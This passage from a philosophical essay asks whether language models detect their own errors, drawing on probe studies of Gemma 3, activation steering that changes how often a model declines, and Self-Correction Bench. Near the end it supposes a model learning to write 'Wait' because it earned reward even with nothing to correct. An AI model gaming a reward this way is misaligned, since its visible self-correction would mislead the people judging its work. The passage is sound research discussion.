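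Infants and most animals don't seem to meet this standard either. It describes well what we expect from a scientist or a judge, but a toddler who reaches for a toy's reflection is still wrong about where the toy is.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that the standard comes from society. In a conversation with a language model, he says, only the human can enforce correctness, because only people can make commitments, face challenges and bear the consequences. He accepts that when researchers planted representations of known concepts in models' states, the models sometimes reported them. But he thinks such results can't change his conclusion, because being answerable is a position in a social practice, not an ability that a test could reveal.

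Fenoglio's argument concerns who has to answer for a false statement, not whether an inner state is inaccurate. He may be right about assertions. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, we hold the company or the user responsible, not the chatbot. But a newborn baby can't be held responsible either, and its eyes can still mislead it.

### Does a language model notice that it is wrong?

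Unlike a simple image recogniser, a language model has an opportunity to check itself. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so its later states can depend on an answer it has already given, even though its weights stay fixed.

Researchers can sometimes detect a model's errors from its internal states, but this doesn't show that the model detects them. In the addition experiment, Sun and colleagues also trained probes that predicted whether an answer would be right with more than 90 percent accuracy. Similar probes worked on the written steps of simple word problems, and the model's accuracy improved when the researchers used them to choose which steps it should redo. But the probes were separate programs that the researchers had trained with the right answers, so by Bickhard's standard the researchers, not the model, had detected the errors.

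In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that a model itself uses. They gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B and had it state its confidence in each answer. They then showed it each question and its answer again, asked whether the answer was correct, and finally asked for a second answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answers to 79.2 percent on the second.

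Gemma accepted 98 percent of its correct answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, it would reject about 15 of its 755 correct answers and 78 of its 245 wrong ones. So when it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong about five times in six, but it accepted most of its wrong answers.

The model had produced its answers by choosing the most probable token at each step. A system with access only to these probabilities could still conclude that it had probably made a mistake, since the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30 percent. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it never could, because the probabilities always favour the answer it gave, but that is too strong. Their results do suggest, though, that Gemma uses something else. They measured how well different signals predicted which of the wrong answers Gemma would reject, on a scale where 0.5 is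 no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Score for predicting which wrong answers Gemma rejects |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer when Gemma wrote it | 0.48 |
| Gemma's stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe on the state at the line break after the answer | at least 0.89 |

A state in this kind of model can depend only on earlier text, so the state at the line break can't be a response to the later request to check the answer. Gemma had apparently assessed the answer before anyone asked it to. The same state also weakly indicated which wrong answers Gemma could correct. Among the wrong answers Gemma changed, a probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with a score of 0.61, while the model's outward signals did no better than guessing.

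To test whether Gemma uses this state, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the numbers for the words of the answer with averages, which almost abolished its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original state only at the line break. In a middle layer, this recovered about 74 percent of the lost ability. Removing the line-break state from an otherwise normal run made no difference, apparently because the state at the last word of the answer carries the same information. In some layers, removing both states reduced the ability more than removing only the one at the last word. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave similar results.

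Probes could also read the assessment from positions just after the line break, but restoring the states there didn't help, so Gemma doesn't seem to use the information at those positions.

These results come close to meeting Bickhard's standard. Gemma has a state that depends on its answer, can conflict with that answer, and affects what happens next. When Gemma rejected a wrong answer, it then gave a different one 97 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when it had accepted one.

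It is less clear that Gemma meets Bielecka and Miłkowski's stricter condition, because its answer and its assessment come from the same weights, trained on the same text, unlike the readings of two independent speed indicators. If that text consistently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, Gemma will probably assess the wrong answer as correct. Kumaran and colleagues also mention work by Bertolazzi and others on small models that detect arithmetic errors by matching digits, which finds inconsistencies without working out the sum.

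The errors that Gemma missed reveal a deeper problem for Bickhard's view. In most of them, the state at the line break also indicated that the answer was right. If the state's function is to represent whether the answer is correct, then the state was false, but no inner check detected this. If the first check can be wrong only when a second check finds it wrong, the second will need a third, and so on. At some point, an assessment has to be wrong simply because the answer doesn't fit the facts. An inner check can show that a system treats some of its states as correctable, but it can't be the only thing that makes them false.

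### Acting on doubt

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether doubt affects a model's decision to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence in the options it chose. When they repeated the questions and allowed it to decline, it declined 56.6 percent of them. A rise of 10 percentage points in its earlier confidence made it about 12 points less likely to decline. The difficulty of the question added little once they accounted for confidence.

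They then altered the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its states over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining, and subtracted the average over 25 on which it hardly did, to get a direction *v*. On 500 other questions, they changed the state *r* in a given layer to *r* + *αv*. Gemma declined 66.5 percent of the questions with the largest negative *α* and 7 percent with the largest positive *α*. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. Because it answered far more questions, its wrong answers rose from about 14 to about 43 percent of all the questions.

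If *v* represents confidence, the researchers gave Gemma false confidence, much as others gave Othello-GPT a false board. But the two groups of questions also differed in how much probability Gemma gave to declining, so *v* may partly represent an inclination to decline. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from a shift of probability away from declining and towards the answers, but such a shift is nearly the same as becoming less likely to decline, so the estimate doesn't settle what *v* represents. The GPT-4o results avoid this problem because the researchers measured its confidence before declining was an option, but those results show only a correlation.

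Neither experiment meets Davidson's standard, which requires the man with the empty pocket to recognise that he himself believed something false. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues found that Gemma detected wrong answers more reliably when it hadn't written them, so its check seems to assess whether an answer fits a question, whoever gave the answer. Unlike dogs, language models can write sentences such as "I was mistaken", but they were trained on many such sentences, so writing them is weak evidence of having the concept.

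Haugeland and Smith would want to see a model look for its own errors without being told to. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when someone else presents them. The models used more words that signal a correction, such as "but" or "however", after errors from outside than after errors in their own text, by 179.5 percent on one set of mathematical problems and 73.6 percent on another. They corrected themselves more often when the researchers added the single word "Wait" after a wrong answer, so they had an ability that they often didn't use.

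People also overlook mistakes in their own writing that they would notice in someone else's, so overlooking them doesn't by itself show that a system is indifferent to the world. Some models trained to reason at length produce words like "Wait" after an error without any help. But a model could learn to write "Wait" because answers containing it tended to earn a higher reward, and keep writing it when there is nothing to correct. None of these experiments tested whether a model meets Haugeland's standard, which requires it to keep checking when the evidence conflicts with its answer, and to give up the answer even where training had rewarded keeping it.
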